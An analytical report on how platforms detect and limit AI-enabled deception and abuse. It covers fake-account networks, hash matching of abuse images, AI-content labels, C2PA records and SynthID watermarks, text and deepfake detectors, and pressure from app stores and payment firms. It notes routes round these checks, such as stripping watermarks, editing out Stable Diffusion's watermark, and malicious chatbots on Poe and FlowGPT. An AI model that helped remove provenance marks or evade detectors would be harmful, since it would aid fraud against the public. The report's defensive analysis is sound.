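Meta looks for groups of fake accounts that people coordinate to manipulate public debate. It removes them for coordinating under false identities, whatever they post and whether or not AI wrote it. *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Gleicher and Franklin, 2023) describes six such networks that Meta removed early that year. One, based in China and aimed at India and Tibet, was active from nine to five on weekdays, Chinese time, with a dip at lunch. A network that Meta had removed the previous September kept the same hours. Outsiders helped with other cases. Microsoft shared information with Meta about an Iranian network, and Reuters journalists tipped it off about one run from Venezuela and the United States.

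Three of the six networks included accounts whose profile photos were probably AI-generated. Unlike a stolen photo, a generated one can't be traced to an original by searching the web. Meta first saw networks use such photos in 2019, according to *Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Gleicher and colleagues, November 2023). By 2022, more than two-thirds of the networks it removed had used them. The photos gave the networks little protection because the accounts still behaved alike, and the photos themselves sometimes led researchers to a network. Older face generators put the eyes in almost the same place every time, which is easy to notice when several faces appear side by side.

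The largest network in the November report was run from China and had 4,789 Facebook accounts posing as Americans. Its operators copied names and photos from the internet instead of using AI-generated faces. They also copied posts from X, including some by members of Congress, and sometimes left in "RT", the mark of a retweet. Because real partisans had written these posts, a program that judged only the text could not have told the fake accounts from real ones.

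Meta concluded that generative AI was unlikely to change much, since skilled propagandists had always had enough content but lacked readers. The Wolf News videos fit that view. However, Meta could only count the networks it caught, so the two-thirds figure excludes any that hid better. In May 2024, one of Meta's policy directors still told reporters that existing defences appeared effective, according to eNCA's *Meta says generative AI deception held in check*.

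A removal also applies only to one company's services. After Meta took down a Russian network with links to employees of the state broadcaster RT, its operators carried on elsewhere, and in October 2023 they announced a new name on Telegram. Spamouflage, the pro-China network behind the Wolf News videos, used more than 50 platforms. Doppelganger, a Russian operation that imitates news websites, was still trying to return in late 2024, though according to Meta's *Q4 2024 Adversarial threat report*, most of its attempts to get fake accounts or run advertisements were quickly blocked. Each return takes the operators time and money, but a government has the resources to fund it.

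Of the 2023 cases, this method best suits the fox8 botnet, whose 1,140 accounts kept linking to the same three websites. It would have done little to stop the Slovak election recording from spreading once real people were sharing it, and nothing to stop phone fraud.

### Matching pictures against lists of known abuse

Platforms find most known child abuse images by comparing digital fingerprints. A typical program shrinks a picture, removes the colour, measures how brightness changes across it, and turns the result into a string of numbers, which is the fingerprint. Two copies of a picture have nearly the same fingerprint even if someone has resized or compressed one of them. The platform compares the fingerprint of each upload with a list from organisations such as NCMEC or the IWF, so nobody has to look at the picture again.

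Matching misses a newly generated image because its fingerprint isn't on any list. The program can detect only whether a picture closely resembles one that an analyst has already assessed, not what the picture shows. An offender with an image model can produce hundreds of different pictures in a day, and an analyst has to assess each one separately. Once a picture is on the list, matching detects copies of it just as well as it detects copies of a photograph.

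In Almendralejo, matching could have kept the fake nudes off other websites after someone reported them, but it couldn't have prevented the first message. The boys also used WhatsApp, which encrypts messages so that the company can't read them.

Victims can add fingerprints themselves. In February 2023, NCMEC opened Take It Down, a service for intimate pictures that show someone under 18, and a British charity runs a similar one for adults. The software calculates the fingerprint on the victim's device, so the picture never leaves it. But the victim needs a copy of the picture, and Francesca Mani of Westfield had never seen the ones her classmates were said to have made.

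Investigators can look for offenders' behaviour here too, which can work even if every picture is new because it doesn't depend on recognising the pictures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2023* (2023) describes specialists who look for signs such as new coded language. Between 2020 and 2023, these specialists broke up 32 abusive networks and removed more than 160,000 accounts.

### Rules and labels for synthetic media

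In its November 2023 report, Meta announced that from 2024 advertisers would have to disclose realistic digital fakes in advertisements about politics, elections or social issues. The rule wouldn't have covered the fake Martin Lewis advertisement, which promoted an investment, and a fraudster wouldn't have obeyed it. Meta also had nearly 100 fact-checking partners. When they rated a post false or altered, Meta showed it to fewer people and refused to run it as an advertisement. Fact-checkers rated deceptive audio during the Slovak campaign, but people who had already listened and moved on wouldn't see the rating.

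Platforms have since begun to label synthetic pictures and videos automatically, mostly by checking the uploaded file for a mark left by the AI tool. In October 2025 Indicator tested this by publishing 516 AI-generated posts on five platforms. The platforms correctly labeled only 169, and Google and Meta regularly missed material from their own tools. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (Mantzarlis, 2026) repeated the test in March with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. In September, *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) used ten tools to make 17 files, each of a person walking down a street, and uploaded them to four platforms.

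| Platform | Labelled in Mantzarlis's test, March 2026 | Labelled in the test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 | 14 of 17 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 |

In September, Instagram labelled all five files from Google, Meta or OpenAI. That is a striking improvement, and the choice of tools doesn't obviously explain it, but five files from one new account are a small sample. Some of the labels also appear only in a post's description, where few people will look.

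Many of the gaps arise because companies fail to read each other's marks. IPTC (2026), a standards body for news media, notes that Instagram recognised some of Meta's AI images in the March test, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. In September TikTok missed both OpenAI files, although both carried a type of mark TikTok says it checks.

Platforms labelled other people's deepfakes less often than the researchers' test uploads. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 400 posts found through searches for risky topics such as war, floods and Donald Trump. They judged 43 to be deepfakes under the European Union's definition, which also covers realistic pictures of invented events. Only 14 of these (33%) had a platform's label, compared with 61% in the upload test. The researchers had left the marks on their own files, whereas someone who wants to deceive can remove them or choose a tool that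 adds none. Some of the posts may also date from before the platforms' current systems. The true labelling rate could be lower than 33%, because the researchers counted only fakes they could recognise by eye.

It is also unclear how much labels help. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which labels informed people and helped counter misinformation. In other studies, labels didn't remove a fake's influence, made people doubt true claims illustrated with AI, or made unlabelled fakes more believable. That last effect is worrying if two-thirds of risky deepfakes have no label. Wrong labels also cause harm, and *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal when human work was labelled as AI.

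Since August 2026, European law has required people who publish deepfakes to disclose that they are deepfakes, but it exempts individuals acting in a purely personal capacity, which could cover a large share of social media users.

Labels are most useful when the maker doesn't try to hide that the content is AI-generated. In March 2023 Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, posted pictures of Trump being arrested and said they came from Midjourney. Other people then shared them without that explanation. An automatic label could have restored it if the mark in the file survived the copying.

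### C2PA metadata and SynthID watermarks

The first of the two main kinds of mark is a signed record attached to the file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for these records. When a camera or an AI tool saves a picture, it calculates a fingerprint of the file, adds a statement of how the picture was made, and signs both with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature. If someone alters the picture, the fingerprint no longer matches, and a forger without the key can't produce a valid signature.

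The record is therefore hard to fake but easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and most platforms discard it when they process an upload, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A missing record proves nothing, since most legitimate pictures lack one too. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that platforms would have to treat any picture without a record as suspect to deter people from removing records. That would be reasonable only if almost every legitimate camera and program attached a signed record, and the first consumer camera to do so, a Leica, appeared in October 2023.

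A valid record describes a file's history. It doesn't show that the content is true, as *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) stresses, although many people assume it does. A signed photograph of a real fire would still mislead people if someone captioned it as an explosion at the Pentagon.

The second kind of mark is a watermark in the content itself. Google's SynthID, introduced in August 2023, makes slight changes across an image that people can't see but Google's software can detect. OpenAI adopted SynthID in 2026. Because the watermark is part of the image, a platform doesn't remove it by discarding the metadata. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test files again, most of the metadata was gone, but Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still find their signals.

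Watermarks can also fail or be removed. EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters, reports that SynthID can fail after heavy compression or editing, and that it missed an AI picture when someone photographed the picture on a screen. People have published tools that they say remove SynthID. Meta has its own watermark, and Reuters found in July 2026 that Meta's detector failed to detect some of the company's images after cropping.

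Most of these detectors recognise only their own company's products, so a journalist with a suspicious picture has to try one after another. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked at 13 companies that make AI tools and found no dedicated public detector for seven of them, although a new Californian law appeared to require one. Only one company's detector could identify all of its own test images. European rules have required providers to mark AI output in a machine-readable way since 2 August, but systems already on the market have until 2 December to comply.

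If the Pentagon picture of May 2023 had carried a watermark, a newsroom could have checked it in the minutes that mattered. But a deceiver can avoid watermarks by using an open-weight model. The original Stable Diffusion software added an invisible watermark, but users could turn it off by editing a line of code. A watermark wouldn't have helped Jennifer DeStefano, because nobody checks the origin of a voice during a phone call.

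### Detectors that look for traces of AI

If content carries no mark showing that it is AI-generated, a detector has to rely on the content alone. On 31 January 2023, OpenAI released a detector for text, a language model trained on pairs of passages about the same topic, one written by a person and one by an AI. On a set of difficult English texts, it labelled 26% of the AI passages and 9% of the human ones "likely AI-written", according to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023).

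OpenAI's classifier for detecting AI-written text caught 26% of it and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text. If a newspaper had used the classifier on 1,000 readers' letters, 100 of them written by a chatbot, it would have flagged 26 of the chatbot's letters and 81 of the 900 genuine ones, so about three in four flags would have been wrong. OpenAI warned users not to rely on the classifier for decisions, and withdrew it on 20 July 2023 because of its "low rate of accuracy".

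OpenAI's classifier for AI-written text was also poorly suited to much of that year's misuse, because the texts were too short. OpenAI called it very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters. An ordinary tweet had at most 280, and a fraudulent email of 150 words has about 900. Researchers instead found the fox8 botnet by searching for a chatbot's stock phrase.

Text detectors have since become much better. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested three commercial detectors in June 2026 on passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages as AI-written, and Originality.ai flagged 19 (4%). All three caught at least 99% of the passages that AI had written from a simple request. When the AI imitated an author's style after reading five samples of their work, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of passages overall, and about a quarter or more of the scientific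 ones.

Even these results may not be good enough for a large platform. A detector that makes no mistakes in 495 tries could still have a true error rate of about 0.6%, or 6,000 false accusations for every million human posts. Epoch AI didn't test short messages, or text that someone had edited or run through a paraphrasing tool. Accurate detection also helps less than it would have in 2023, because so many honest people now write with AI that knowing a chatbot wrote an email doesn't show that the email is a fraud.

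Detectors for pictures and video are weaker in real use. Researchers often measure them by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real item. Guessing gives 50%. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Purdue University study, tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos that had circulated in politics, some of them genuine. The best academic or government tool reached an AUC of about 75% on images and 74% on videos. Paid tools generally did better, but they also struggled, especially with video.

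Deepfake detectors do worse on social networks partly because developers usually train them on clean laboratory fakes. Social networks shrink and compress what people post, which removes some of the faint traces detectors need. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) tested detectors on more than 500,000 deepfake images, and fewer than half of the detectors scored above 60%. Ordinary JPEG compression could make them significantly worse. In another test, on deepfakes that people had shared in 2024, no commercial system reached 90% accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026).

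A fact-checker can use a score from such a tool to identify clips that deserve a closer look. This helps in cases like the Slovak recording, where the file was public and AFP's fact-checkers could question people as well as analyse the sound. The score is too weak to justify deleting posts automatically. Nor did detection help the Arup employee in Hong Kong, who had no detector running during his video meeting.

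### App stores, payment firms and model-sharing sites

People who misuse AI often depend on other businesses to run their ads, distribute their app, process card payments, or host their chatbot. Any of these businesses can refuse them without proving how a particular picture was made.

App stores review programs before they sell them, but a reviewer sees only what a program does at the time. Meta's reports from 2023 describe spies in South Asia who removed some of the malicious functions from their apps, probably to get them into official stores. Meta reported several of these apps to Google, and they disappeared from its store. None is known to have involved AI, but undressing services can similarly disguise themselves as photo editors. An app store could have hindered the boys in Almendralejo, who relied on ready-made apps, but not someone who could install Stable Diffusion.

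Advertising is a weak point because platforms earn money from it. In June 2025, Meta sued the maker of an undressing app for repeatedly getting advertisements past its reviewers. In March 2026, a briefing listed on Indicator's *AI labels* page reported that Meta was still making money from such services.

Payment companies have power over misuse even though they are far removed from the harm, because many undressing services took ordinary cards. In May 2025, under pressure from its payment companies, Civitai, a website where people share image models, banned models that imitate real people. This made the models harder to find for a while, but users had already saved copies, and 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face that July.

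Sellers of criminal chatbots avoided the card companies. WormGPT took cryptocurrency, and some similar shops used BTCPay Server, free software that a seller can run without a payment company. Fraudsters who target the public have more trouble avoiding banks. The bank in Baotou was able to help halt most of Mr Guo's transfer without needing to know whether the face on the screen was real.

The best evidence of how hosts respond to complaints comes from Lin and colleagues, who followed up on the 198 malicious chatbots they had found on Poe and FlowGPT. They reported their findings to FlowGPT in October 2023 and to Poe that November. Poe asked for the chatbots' names, and FlowGPT didn't reply. The researchers checked again in March 2024.

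| Website | Malicious chatbots found | Still available in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Poe | 125 | 87 (70%) |
| FlowGPT | 73 | 63 (86%) |

Of the 198 chatbots that Lin and colleagues reported to their hosts as malicious, 150 stayed up, and the researchers found no clear evidence that the other 48 disappeared because of their reports. The hosts might not have considered all of them malicious, since the researchers' test was easy to meet. Poe has less excuse for leaving up the account that the seller of XXXGPT used to demonstrate his product. The account openly broke Poe's rules and stayed up from July 2023 until at least March 2024. XXXGPT's shop was still open in June 2024, as was BLACKHATGPT's, which used the mainstream web host Netlify.

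Of the nine paid services the researchers had obtained, five had stopped working by March 2024. Two went down with their host websites, for unknown reasons. The other three stopped working because OpenAI retired the older models they used, which it did for all customers and not to prevent crime. FreedomGPT was still available. It apparently ran on a modified version of Llama 2, which Meta had no way to retire.
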